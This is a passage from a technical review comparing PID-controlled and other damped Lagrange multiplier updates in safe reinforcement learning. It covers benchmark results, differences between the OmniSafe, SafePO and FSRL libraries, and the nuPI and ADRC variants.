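| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (283.8) | 2,940 (315.4) | 3,366 (387.0) |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506.3) | 2,727 (323.5) | 2,204 (376.7) |

If only results within the cost limit count, the integral-only update beats PI in four of the eight rows and PI wins the other four. The winner also changes with the limit. On Ant, PI does better at a limit of 25 and the integral-only update does better at 400, while on Hopper the reverse is true. Several of these gaps are smaller than the variation in the results, so the exact count is uncertain, but neither update is clearly better. Spoor and colleagues reach the same conclusion across all eight tasks and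 recommend testing any Lagrangian method at several cost limits.

The fixed multipliers did badly for a different reason. Each was derived from 250 training runs on its task, yet at a limit of 25 all four velocity costs ended below 7. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to the smoothing of their curves. The automatic updates came much closer to the limit in a single run, which strongly supports using feedback, whether integral-only or PID.

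In the first version, the integral-only update matched the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to training proceeding very differently when λ can change. With a fixed λ of 4.33, cost gets 81% of the weight from the first iteration, whereas a multiplier that starts at 1 initially gives it 50%, which probably leaves the agent more room to learn the task first.

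### Gains too small to damp the swings

The revised study used only one PI setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001, which Spoor and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The equal gains are also a problem because they make the proportional term contribute only as much as one iteration of the integral term. In the 2020 runs that showed the clearest damping, K_P was 100 times K_I.

This setting provides little damping. Judging by the one-parameter oscillator, K_P should be about 95 times K_I for swings that last 300 iterations, but the study's K_P was only about 1% of that value. Smoothing weakens the damping further, so in practice this controller is an integral-only update with a very small step size.

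The integral-only update also moves λ much faster than the PI controller. Its learning rate was 0.035, which is 350 times the PI controller's K_I. Even if an optimiser such as Adam limited each step to about 0.035, the integral-only update would move λ seven times as fast as the PI controller at a violation of 50.

The comparison is therefore mostly between a fast integral update and a slow one. It provides good evidence that no single set of gains suits every task and cost limit, but little evidence about what a well-chosen K_P can do. The first version's claim that PID control only moves the stability problem into the choice of gains may well be right, but testing it would require a search over K_P at a fixed K_I.

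### No clear difference in Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, tuned a PI controller but found no significant difference from TRPO-Lagrangian. Their method, Sauté, adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations and penalises the agent once the allowance runs out. It is designed to keep every episode within the limit, not just the average.

They used K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 on three tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region. Point Goal and Car Goal are simplified Safety Gym tasks in which the hazard stays in the same place and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The costs below come from training episodes, and each quantile is the cost that the given share of episodes did not exceed.

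| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Unconstrained TRPO | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| Reacher | TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Reacher | PI controller | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
| Point Goal | Unconstrained TRPO | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Point Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Point Goal | PI controller | 18.24 | 52.00 | 59.78 |
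| Car Goal | Unconstrained TRPO | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
| Car Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| Car Goal | PI controller | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |

Returns were almost identical within each task. In Car Goal, the PI controller had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but a higher 99% quantile. This can happen because the controller responds only to average cost, so it treats nine episodes at 0 and one at 140 the same as ten episodes at 14. The 99% quantile depends on the costliest 1% of episodes, so a few bad ones can raise it substantially.

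The two Safety Gym tasks could hardly have shown a difference between the updates, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO. In Point Goal, the limit was 20 and unconstrained TRPO averaged 16.18. When an agent meets the limit without a penalty, λ stays near zero and there is little oscillation to damp.

Reacher is a better test because its limit of 10 was well below the unconstrained cost. The PI controller cut the 99% quantile on this task by 26%, from 14.85 to 10.94, with the same return. Sootla and colleagues caution that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on Reacher, so the gain may be partly chance. They acknowledge that PID control made training somewhat more stable, but base their negative conclusion on final performance.

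### Steadier costs and lower returns in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *Case Study* gives the most favourable later account of PID control. It compares training costs on four tasks, over 10 million steps and five seeds, by the largest violations and how often cost stays below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's costs fluctuated widely, while CPPO-PID markedly reduced the extremes.

The results appear only as plotted distributions, without numbers. The plots also omit all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is an odd choice for a comparison of extremes because it removes the worst episodes. Wider swings also raise the cutoff, so a method that has them can have larger violations before they are excluded.

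OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives the missing numbers for final policies on 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25. The next table summarises the results for its eight navigation tasks. The spread is the average of the standard deviations OmniSafe lists for cost.

| | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 32.6 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 24.0 |
| Average spread of cost | 55.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
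| Tasks within the limit | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

With PPO, the PID controller barely changed the average cost but cut the spread of costs by almost three-quarters. However, it also lowered the agent's return on all eight tasks.

The drop in spread calls for some caution because a similar gap exists between two algorithms that have no multiplier. Unconstrained PPO has an average spread of 94.7 on these tasks, and unconstrained TRPO has 21.6. PPO may produce more erratic costs here, in which case the PID controller greatly reduced that variation. But OmniSafe benchmarks its algorithms in groups, and all those in the group with PPO and PPO-Lagrangian have large spreads, so OmniSafe may calculate spread differently between groups.

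This doubt applies less to the TRPO results, which show a smaller benefit. PID control reduced the spread by about a quarter and the average cost from 28.7 to 24.0. It also lowered the return on six of the eight tasks.

### Two answers from one benchmark

Ji and colleagues ran the same PPO comparison with their SafePO library and got opposite results at different stages of training. During training, CPPO-PID entered the region they label "Strongly Unsafe" less often than PPO-Lagrangian and spent more time in safe states, with similar rewards. They concluded that a PID controller effectively reduces oscillation.

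Their scores for single-agent algorithms look much worse for PID. CPPO-PID exceeded the cost limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on six. CPPO-PID's average cost was 1.20 times the limit, compared with 0.84 times for PPO-Lagrangian. It exceeded the limit on all five Circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for moving along a circle that extends beyond the safe area.

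CPPO-PID stayed within the limit on all six velocity tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only on Swimmer. CPPO-PID also earned a higher return on four of the six.

These findings are compatible. A controller can prevent the worst violations during training and still settle slightly above the limit, or above it on some tasks and below it on others. Which result matters more depends on whether training itself has to be safe.

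Spoor and colleagues also raise the option of deploying the best policy found during training. Oscillation would then do little harm, as long as at least one policy combined a high return with an acceptable cost.

### CPPO-PID as a baseline for CSPO

Belouadah and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID as baselines for their method, CSPO, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. They ran everything in OmniSafe, so their results are easy to compare with that library's own figures. Each cell gives return, with cost in brackets, and the cost limit is 25 throughout.

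| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe | CPPO-PID, OmniSafe | PPO-Lagrangian, Belouadah and colleagues | CPPO-PID, Belouadah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,262 (12.1) | 3,213 (14.3) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,946 (3.4) | 2,838 (8.1) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,713 (9.0) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Humanoid | 6,624 (5.9) | 6,579 (3.8) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
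| Swimmer | 65 (28.0) | 91 (19.1) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) |
| CarButton | 0.3 (55.5) | −1.4 (14.6) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) |
| CarGoal | 13.3 (21.7) | 10.6 (30.7) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | 4.6 (20.8) | 1.2 (29.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| PointGoal | 13.0 (25.8) | 8.4 (25.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |

In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, CPPO-PID's return was at least as high as PPO-Lagrangian's on all five locomotion tasks but lower on all four navigation tasks. It was 29% of PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal and 15% on PointButton, even though the costs were similar.

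PPO-Lagrangian's results changed just as much between the two sets of runs. Its CarGoal return was 13.3 in OmniSafe's benchmark and 27.7 in the newer runs, which used the same library and limit. Training settings alone can evidently double a return, so a gap of that size between separately published results is weak evidence about their multipliers.

Belouadah and colleagues disqualify any method whose average cost exceeds 25. The rule is clear but harsh, given the noise. CPPO-PID fails it on PointGoal with a cost of 25.1, which has a confidence interval of ±3.7.

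They also introduce three measures of the training run, which usefully supplement final averages. Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit, time to safety is the number of epochs that a violation lasts, and reward preservation is how much return the agent keeps while it recovers. However, they count violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the first approach to the limit, when a derivative term is most useful. A policy that settles exactly at the limit would still exceed it in about 50% of epochs because of noise, so the frequency needs to be reported with the size of the violations.

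### Why navigation and locomotion differ

CPPO-PID is ahead on Hopper and behind on CarGoal in all three sets of PPO results, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Ji and colleagues observed that oscillation is strongest on navigation tasks, where the layout is random, and a proportional term passes some of that noise on to λ.

The timing of the first violations probably matters more. A robot that has not yet learned to walk cannot break a speed limit, so in the velocity tasks the agent can learn to move before the penalty appears. In the navigation tasks, even an untrained robot drifts into hazards, so the penalty begins at once.

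SafePO's PID gains make that early penalty severe. At a violation of 50, λ passes 5 within ten iterations, which gives cost more than 83% of the weight. PPO-Lagrangian takes over 140 iterations to reach the same λ, so its agent has much longer to learn that reaching goals earns reward.

Stooke and colleagues scaled their costs down, so a K_I of 0.01 on raw costs moves λ as fast as a K_I of 0.1 in their experiments. This match is only approximate because iterations differ in length between the set-ups. Returns no longer stayed high in their experiments when K_I was 0.1, and the low returns on navigation look like the same effect of an integral term that is too fast.

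The results of Belouadah and colleagues give this explanation some support. They also tested APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian objective and so should provide much the same damping as a proportional term. APPO earned rewards of 26.0 on CarGoal, 23.1 on PointGoal and 9.0 on PointButton, with costs within about 1 of the limit, while CPPO-PID earned 6.2, 6.4 and 1.4. This suggests that damping itself did not prevent agents from learning to navigate. CPPO-PID's gains are a more likely cause, although nobody has rerun it on these tasks with smaller gains.

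### The base algorithm and the cost limit

The choice between PPO and TRPO can matter more than how the multiplier is updated. In OmniSafe's results for CarGoal1, TRPO-PID had a return of 25.5 and TRPO-Lagrangian 27.0, both about twice the return of either PPO version. On PointGoal1, TRPO-PID had a slightly higher return and a slightly lower cost than TRPO-Lagrangian. A poor score for CPPO-PID therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence against PID control in general.

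There is almost no evidence on how these methods perform with algorithms that learn from stored past experience. Spoor and colleagues ran a preliminary test of one such algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on PointCircle1 with fixed multipliers. Its trade-off between return and cost was less favourable than PPO's. They did not test SAC with a PID controller.

The cost limit affects how hard it is for the controller to enforce the constraint. OmniSafe, Ji and colleagues, and Belouadah and colleagues all used a limit of 25 for every task. Spoor and colleagues plotted the best return achievable at each cost level and found that the same limit can be strict on one task and lenient on another. In Hopper, return rises steeply with the allowed cost up to about 25, more slowly from 25 to 300, and steeply again above 300.

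Where return rises steeply with the constraint limit, a method that settles slightly below the limit loses a lot of return, so small differences in control can reverse a ranking. Those differences hardly matter where return barely changes with the limit. Spoor and colleagues don't recommend the usual limit of 25 for any of their eight tasks. They recommend at least two limits for each task, one strict and one lenient, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1 or 5 and 400 for Ant.

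### Who tuned the PID controller

Sootla and colleagues tuned their controller most carefully, but the limit hardly constrained the agent on two of their three tasks. In the comparisons by Spoor and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and OmniSafe, the researchers had no rival method to promote, but each group used either a single set of gains or library defaults. This puts PID at a disadvantage if it needs different gains for different tasks.

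There is more reason to doubt the CSPO comparison because CSPO's developers were testing a method that competes with their own. They chose CSPO's main setting separately for locomotion (0.85) and navigation (0.3), but their description of the experiments doesn't mention doing the same for the PID gains. CPPO-PID did worst on navigation. The ADRC comparison has a similar weakness.

None of these groups repeated the main 2020 experiment, which varied K_P and K_I together and summed violations over the whole run. Their results give users a fairly good idea of what to expect from PID control with untuned gains: steadier costs in many cases, good results on velocity tasks, and often poor returns on navigation. They do not show how a tuned PID controller compares with an equally tuned integral-only update when the limit binds.

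## Which libraries include PID Lagrangians, and how their versions differ

The open-source libraries OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL all include PID Lagrangians, but OmniSafe and FSRL calculate λ so differently that the same gains can produce quite different training runs.

### What each library contains

Stooke and colleagues wrote their own controller in rlpyt, a reinforcement learning library that Stooke developed, and tested it only with PPO. OpenAI's safety-starter-agents library, released in 2019 before the PID paper came out, has no PID version. Its PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian have only integral-type multipliers. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, note that nobody had updated the library since its release and that it depends on TensorFlow 1, which is long obsolete.

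| Library | Algorithms with a PID multiplier | Base algorithms | Default K_P, K_I, K_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlpyt | The 2020 research code | PPO | Chosen for each experiment |
| safety-starter-agents | None | | |
| OmniSafe | CPPOPID, TRPOPID, DDPGPID, TD3PID, SACPID | PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC | Set in configuration files |
| SafePO | CPPOPID | PPO | 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 |
| FSRL | PPOLagrangian, TRPOLagrangian, SACLagrangian, DDPGLagrangian | PPO, TRPO, SAC, DDPG | 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 |

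DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, which means they learn from stored past experience as well as from new episodes. OmniSafe's 2023 paper lists only their integral-only versions, so the PID versions came later. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives results for both versions on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. Across the 30 combinations of algorithm and task, the PID versions met the limit in 19 and the integral-only versions in 22, so these results give no reason to expect that switching to PID will automatically help.

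OmniSafe also has two algorithms, PPOSimmerPID and TRPOSimmerPID, that are easy to mistake for PID Lagrangians. OmniSafe lists them under a separate heading. Its 2023 paper groups them with Sauté RL as alternative formulations of the problem rather than as Lagrangian methods, so their scores shouldn't count as evidence about PID multipliers.

PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University, publishes both OmniSafe and SafePO, and nine of the ten people who wrote the OmniSafe paper also wrote the paper that introduced SafePO. If the two libraries use the same setting, it may only be because the same people chose it for both.

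OmniSafe was still among the team's featured projects in July 2026. SafePO has been less active. As of May 2025, its last code change was from March 2024, according to the *Safe Policy Optimization* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects.

### When "PPO-Lagrangian" already means PID

In OmniSafe and SafePO, the plain Lagrangian algorithms use the integral-only update, and users have to choose the PID version by name. In FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning), all four Lagrangian algorithms use a PID controller by default, although none has "PID" in its name. To get an integral-only update, users have to set K_P and K_D to zero.

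In a results table, "PPO-Lagrangian" can refer to different methods depending on the library. If a paper used FSRL's version with its default settings, the baseline already has proportional and derivative terms, so a new method that beats it has beaten a PID Lagrangian. If the paper used OmniSafe's version, the baseline uses the update without those terms, which tends to oscillate.

FSRL's two off-policy algorithms, SACLagrangian and DDPGLagrangian, train the policy on stored experience but update the multiplier λ only from newly collected episodes. According to FSRL, these algorithms may fail if the multiplier is also learned off-policy. One likely reason is that stored episodes reflect how earlier policies behaved, so a controller that relied on them would respond even later to a change in cost.

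### OmniSafe's options

The options in OmniSafe's PID class are poorly explained, and a few don't do what their names suggest. The table below follows the source code.

| Option | What it does to λ |
|---|---|
| `pid_d_delay` | Sets how many updates back the derivative looks. At 0, the first update fails with an error. |
| `pid_delta_p_ema_alpha` | Smooths the violation for the proportional term. 0 means no smoothing. 1 freezes the signal at zero, so K_P has no effect. |
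| `pid_delta_d_ema_alpha` | Does the same to the cost signal for the derivative term. |
| `sum_norm` | Switches off the cap on λ. |
| `diff_norm` | Keeps the integral term and λ between 0 and 1, and switches off the cap. |
| `penalty_max` | Caps λ, but only if `sum_norm` and `diff_norm` are both off. |
| `lagrangian_multiplier_init` | Sets the starting value of the integral term. |

The two normalisation switches, `sum_norm` and `diff_norm`, cause the most confusion. OmniSafe's PID class doesn't normalise the sum or the difference of the cost, although one copy of the documentation says these switches do. `sum_norm` probably refers to dividing the policy's objective by 1 + λ, and `diff_norm` to weighting reward by 1 − λ and cost by λ. The class only supplies λ, so the policy's code has to apply either weighting.

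With `diff_norm` on, the multiplier and the policy objective can easily end up mismatched. A λ between 0 and 1 suits a policy that maximises (1 − λ)J − λJ_C, because the weight on cost can then range from 0 to 1. If the policy's code divides by 1 + λ, as in the original algorithm, that weight can never exceed one half, and the agent might stay above the cost limit however high the gains are.

`penalty_max` is also easy to misuse. It sets no cap when `sum_norm` is on. When `sum_norm` and `diff_norm` are both off, it caps λ but not the integral term, which can keep growing. For example, if K_I is 0.01, the cap is 10, and the cost stays 50 above the limit for 100 updates, the integral term reaches 50. If the cost then settles at 20 below the limit, λ stays at the cap for about another 200 updates. `diff_norm` avoids this problem by also limiting the integral term.

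The initial multiplier goes into the integral term, so the first λ used in training the policy can differ from it. For example, with an initial value of 1, SafePO's gains, the smoothing from the 2020 experiments, and a first cost of 5 against a limit of 25, the first λ is about 0.7.

OmniSafe's integral term has one practical advantage over FSRL's. It stores the violations already multiplied by K_I, so changing K_I during a run doesn't make λ jump, whereas the same change does make λ jump in FSRL, which stores the raw sum.

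### The same gains in two controllers

FSRL's controller is much shorter. It has no smoothing and no cap, and the multiplier always starts at zero. The derivative term uses the difference between each violation and the previous one.

The example below shows how large the effect is. Both controllers use FSRL's default gains, and OmniSafe's also uses the smoothing (0.95 and 0.9) and 15-update delay from the 2020 experiments, with no cap. The cost has long been at its limit of 25 and the integral is zero when the cost jumps to 45 and stays there. The values of λ are calculated from the two libraries' source code.

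| Updates since the jump | λ in FSRL | λ in OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 15 | 1.15 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

FSRL's controller responds most strongly at the first update and then drops by two-thirds, because its derivative term lasts for only one update. OmniSafe's takes 15 updates to peak. If a single batch had unusually high costs, FSRL's policy would get one sharp penalty, while OmniSafe's would barely be affected. If the cost had really risen, FSRL's controller would respond much sooner. Neither behaviour is wrong, but they differ too much to treat the two controllers as one method with the same settings.

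Noise widens the gap. If each batch again averages 13 episodes and single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, FSRL's derivative term would add about 0.6 to λ on average, even if the true cost never changed. λ would also jump from one update to the next.

Unlike OmniSafe, FSRL calculates its derivative from the violation, so the derivative term reacts when the limit changes. FSRL has a function for changing the limit during training. If the cost is steady at 50 and the experimenter lowers the limit from 50 to 25, the derivative term adds 2.5 to λ for one update.

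Two more details in FSRL's code can catch users out:

- The default cost limit in the policy class is infinity. The second controller update then subtracts infinity from infinity, and λ becomes "not a number", which ruins the policy's loss. Anyone who builds a policy directly from this class has to set a limit.
- FSRL saves each controller's state with the policy, but its loading code never restores it. PyTorch hands the loading function the saved list itself, while the function looks for an entry named `_extra_state` inside that list and finds none. A restarted run therefore begins with the integral at zero unless the user restores each controller by hand.

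### Differences outside the controller

Two libraries could compute the same λ and still train different policies, because λ is a weight whose effect depends on what it multiplies.

By default, FSRL's PPO algorithm rescales the reward advantages and the cost advantages in each batch so that both have a standard deviation of 1. This largely removes the effect of reward units, much like the gradient balancing that Stooke and colleagues proposed. It also changes how the gains depend on cost units. If every cost becomes ten times larger, the gains need to be ten times smaller with the rescaling, but a hundred times smaller without it.

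The libraries also differ in how they combine reward and cost. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. FSRL keeps the two terms separate and applies PPO's clipping only to the reward term, whereas Stooke and colleagues clipped both. An unclipped cost term does not discourage large policy changes, so the same λ may have a stronger effect in FSRL, at least until the library's check on the total policy change ends the update early.

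These differences make the default gains hard to compare, although FSRL's look much more conservative than SafePO's. At a violation of 50, SafePO's integral term adds 0.5 to λ per update, while FSRL's adds 0.025. K_P is 100 times K_I in FSRL but only 10 times in SafePO, so damping should play a larger part in FSRL. A fast integral term is a plausible reason for CPPO-PID's poor returns on navigation tasks, so running SafePO with a ratio closer to FSRL's would be useful.

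Settings have also changed within a single library. The changelog for one OmniSafe release lists a change labelled "Fix(simmer, PID)", which repaired Simmer's performance and tuned parameters. The two copies of the PID class in OmniSafe's documentation calculate λ in the same way, so the formula seems to have been stable. Even so, a paper that reports using OmniSafe's defaults doesn't fully specify its controller unless it also gives the version.

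To make a PID result reproducible, a paper needs to report the three gains, the smoothing, the derivative interval, any cap, the initial integral, the scaling of rewards and costs, and the number of episodes per update, because the algorithm's name doesn't specify any of them.

### PID Lagrangians in recent papers

A method can be included in a library without being a standard baseline. OmniSafe's GitHub repository had about 1,100 stars in July 2026, but the stars are for a library of dozens of algorithms and don't measure how many people run CPPOPID.

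Recent papers are better evidence, and they use PID control in two ways. The first is as a baseline. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with PID control, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* compared ADRC Lagrangian methods with it. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the PID controller with one that plans ahead, and treats PID control as the method to outperform. The ADRC and predictive papers both present PID control as a special case of their own framework. PID control therefore seems to be an expected comparison for researchers who design new multiplier updates.

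Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, who worked on OmniSafe and SafePO, also co-wrote the ADRC paper, so this group of papers isn't entirely independent of the libraries either.

PID control is also a component of other methods, such as TCRL's training against attacks and Marvel's fine-tuning of pretrained policies. Using the controller for another purpose is arguably a better sign of adoption than including it in a benchmark comparison.

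Two other papers from 2026, one on power limits for underwater vehicles and one on constrained multi-agent learning, still use the integral-only multiplier update in their own methods. It has fewer settings and a more developed convergence theory, which are good reasons to choose it when the multiplier update isn't a team's main interest.

We can't tell from these examples what share of safe reinforcement learning papers include a PID baseline, or how that compares with PPO-Lagrangian. That would take a systematic count. Searching for algorithm names would not be enough, because it would misclassify every default FSRL run of PPOLagrangian as an integral-only baseline.

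## Other damped multiplier updates and when to prefer them

Researchers have proposed several other ways to steady the multiplier. Most still combine a proportional and an integral term in some form, and each addresses a particular weakness of PID control, such as gains that don't suit the task or a single λ that penalises every state equally. The largest comparison of these methods with PID control used default PID gains, so some of their reported advantages might shrink against better-tuned gains.

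### Why momentum makes the oscillation worse

Momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient methods. Each step includes a decaying share of earlier steps, so the parameters keep moving in a direction that has worked so far. For λ this is usually harmful, and Sohrabi and colleagues explained why with νPI, a PI controller that smooths the violation before the proportional term uses it:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)Δ

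λ = (λ_0 + K_P ξ + K_I ΣΔ)₊

Here ξ is an exponential moving average of the violation, and ν = 0 gives an ordinary PI controller. Stooke and colleagues had already smoothed their proportional signal with a coefficient of 0.95, so their controller with K_D = 0 is nearly the same as νPI, with small differences at start-up and at the floor. The newer paper mainly adds an explanation of why the update works.

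Away from the floor, each iteration changes λ by

K_IΔ + K_P(1 − ν)(Δ − ξ_prev),

where ξ_prev is the previous average. The first part is the integral-only update, and the second compares the current violation with the recent past. The table uses K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.1 and no smoothing, and the previous violation was 20.

| Violation now | Integral-only change in λ | νPI change in λ | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
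| 25 | +0.25 | +0.75 | A: same direction, faster |
| 19 | +0.19 | +0.09 | B: same direction, slower |
| 10 | +0.10 | −0.90 | C: opposite direction |
| −5 | −0.05 | −2.55 | A: same direction, faster |

Mode C prevents most of the overshoot because λ starts to fall while the policy is still over the limit but improving quickly. In this example, λ falls once the violation drops below 18.2. Smoothing with ν = 0.95 lowers that threshold to 6.7, so λ starts to fall much later.

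Sohrabi and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with momentum is a special case of νPI. For a step size α and ordinary (Polyak) momentum with coefficient β, the equivalent settings are ν = β and

K_I = α/(1 − β), K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)².

With the common choice of β = 0.9, K_P is −9 times K_I. In the oscillator model, a negative K_P reduces friction. Nesterov momentum, a popular variant, gives K_P = −αβ²/(1 − β)², which is never positive.

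Negative momentum produces only a small positive K_P. The ratio K_P/K_I is −β/(1 − β), which stays below 0.5 for any β between −1 and 0. The rule of thumb for starting values gives a ratio of about 95 for swings that last 300 iterations.

The theorem also suggests that SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian may oscillate more than plain gradient ascent would, because its Adam updates include momentum. Adam also rescales each step, so the theorem doesn't cover it exactly.

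### νPI on problems with less noise

None of the νPI experiments involves reinforcement learning. The clearest one trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on two kinds of iris flower. Each training example has its own constraint and multiplier, and a standard solver can compute the correct multipliers for comparison. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned every method, and only νPI converged to the correct multipliers, although every method that didn't diverge classified all the flowers correctly. Convergence required a K_P of at least 1, and larger K_P values widened the range of K_I that worked.

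The fairness test used census data to train a small neural network that had to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten demographic groups. Without constraints, the worst group's rate differed from the overall rate by 20 percentage points. Gradient ascent and νPI both cut this gap to about 1.7 points, but νPI reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent.

That result needed heavy smoothing, with ν = 0.99. With ν = 0, the multipliers became unstable. This is a concern for reinforcement learning because a cost estimate from 13 episodes is much noisier than the constraint measurements in the fairness test, which were made on the entire training set once per pass through the data.

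The sparsity test limited each layer of an image classifier to 30% of its connections. The table shows how far the layers ended up from that target, in percentage points. A negative number means a layer lost more connections than necessary. The second column comes from the momentum formula above.

| Method | K_P/K_I | Lowest and highest violation | Range | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | −0.43 | −26.3 to −2.3 | 24.0 | 82.5% |
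| Gradient ascent | 0 | −27.8 to −5.2 | 22.0 | 84.1% |
| Momentum, β = −0.3 | 0.23 | −27.1 to −6.7 | 20.6 | 83.4% |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | 0.33 | −26.5 to −7.9 | 18.9 | 83.6% |
| νPI | K_P = 8 | −1.7 to 0.1 | 1.8 | 86.2% |
| Gradient ascent with dual restarts | | 0.0 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 85.3% |

The range narrows as K_P/K_I rises, which matches the theorem, but negative momentum can't raise the ratio enough to make much difference. νPI used the same K_P for every layer.

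Dual restarts, which reset λ to zero as soon as the model meets the constraint, gave an even narrower range than νPI but left some layers slightly over the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that noise can trigger a false reset. In reinforcement learning, a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit would appear safe in about half the batches, and each of those batches would reset λ to zero.

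For tuning, they suggest choosing a large K_P first and then trying values of K_I around a step size that works for gradient ascent. In the sparsity test, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot, so bisection could find the right value. This reverses the order proposed earlier for PID Lagrangians, which was to tune K_I first. Starting with a large K_P is sensible when measurements are nearly exact, but with noisy episode costs it would make λ jitter and could hide the effect of K_I.

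These tests support a positive K_P and explain why momentum is a poor substitute. They provide little evidence about safety during training, since Sohrabi and colleagues judged the methods by their final results.

### Gains that adjust to the task

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an established method in control engineering, to address the need to retune PID gains for every task. ADRC treats everything unknown about the system as a single "disturbance", which it estimates and cancels as the system runs, so the designer doesn't need a detailed model.

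For safe reinforcement learning, the method assumes that λ acts on the acceleration of the cost:

J̈_C = f − λ,

where f is the disturbance. It covers noise, changes in the policy and anything else that moves the cost. Here λ acts like a force, so a derivative term supplies friction, not mass as in the earlier oscillator.

The controller doesn't compare the cost with the limit straight away. It uses a temporary target r, which starts at the first measured cost and moves smoothly to d:

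r(t) = d + [(J_0 − d)(1 + c_r t) + v_0 t]e^(−c_r t)

J_0 and v_0 are the initial cost and its rate of change, and c_r sets how quickly the target tightens. Suppose the cost is initially steady at 65, the limit is 25, and c_r is 0.1 per update. The target is then 54 after 10 updates, 41 after 20 and 27 after 50. The controller allows early violations by design to avoid a sudden large penalty.

If the cost starts below the limit, the same formula makes the constraint stricter. A robot that can't walk yet might have a cost of zero, which gives a target of only 6.6 after ten updates. The robot could therefore receive a penalty while its cost is far below the limit of 25.

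The disturbance observer supplies an estimate f̂. It works out how the cost should have accelerated under the current λ and attributes any difference to f. In the sign-corrected version in the paper's appendix, the estimate changes at the rate ω(f − f̂), so a higher observer gain ω makes it catch up faster. The multiplier is then

λ = k_ap(J_C − r) + k_ad(J̇_C − ṙ) + f̂ − r̈.

The first two terms steer the cost towards the target, f̂ cancels the estimated disturbance, and r̈ accounts for the target's own motion.

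### Is PID control a special case?

Substituting the observer's formula into the update turns it back into a PID controller, with the error measured from r:

K_P = k_ap + ωk_ad, K_I = ωk_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω,

plus the small correction −r̈. Setting r = d and holding ω fixed gives ordinary PID control, which is the basis for the claim that PID Lagrangians are a special case. But the reverse is nearly true as well. At a fixed ω, ADRC is PID control with a moving target, and the observer adds no separate term. The real additions are the moving target and the automatic choice of ω.

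The claim also depends on a condition that the default PID gains don't meet. If f provides no friction, a PID controller in this model settles only when K_P K_D is greater than K_I. Only then can positive values of k_ap, k_ad and ω reproduce it. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, the product is 0.001, a tenth of K_I. The derivative delay of ten updates in the experiments makes K_D effectively ten times larger, which brings the controller to the boundary, where swings neither grow nor shrink. Real training must provide some friction, because Stooke and colleagues' PI controllers damped the oscillation with K_D = 0.

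The paper's theorem about phase lag compares the observer's estimate with the integral term alone, so it doesn't prove that ADRC lags less than a complete PID controller.

Anyone implementing the method should take the gains from the equations, because the printed pseudocode sets K_D to ω + k_ap, but the derivation gives ω + k_ad.

### Can the safe observer gain be known?

The main practical promise of ADRC is a lower bound on ω that guarantees convergence in the model. Two parts of the bound are simple:

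ω > (L_1 − k_ap)/k_ad and ω > L_2 − k_ad.

L_1 and L_2 limit how strongly the disturbance can depend on the cost and on how fast the cost changes. Another part comes from a fourth-degree polynomial that also involves a limit on outside noise.

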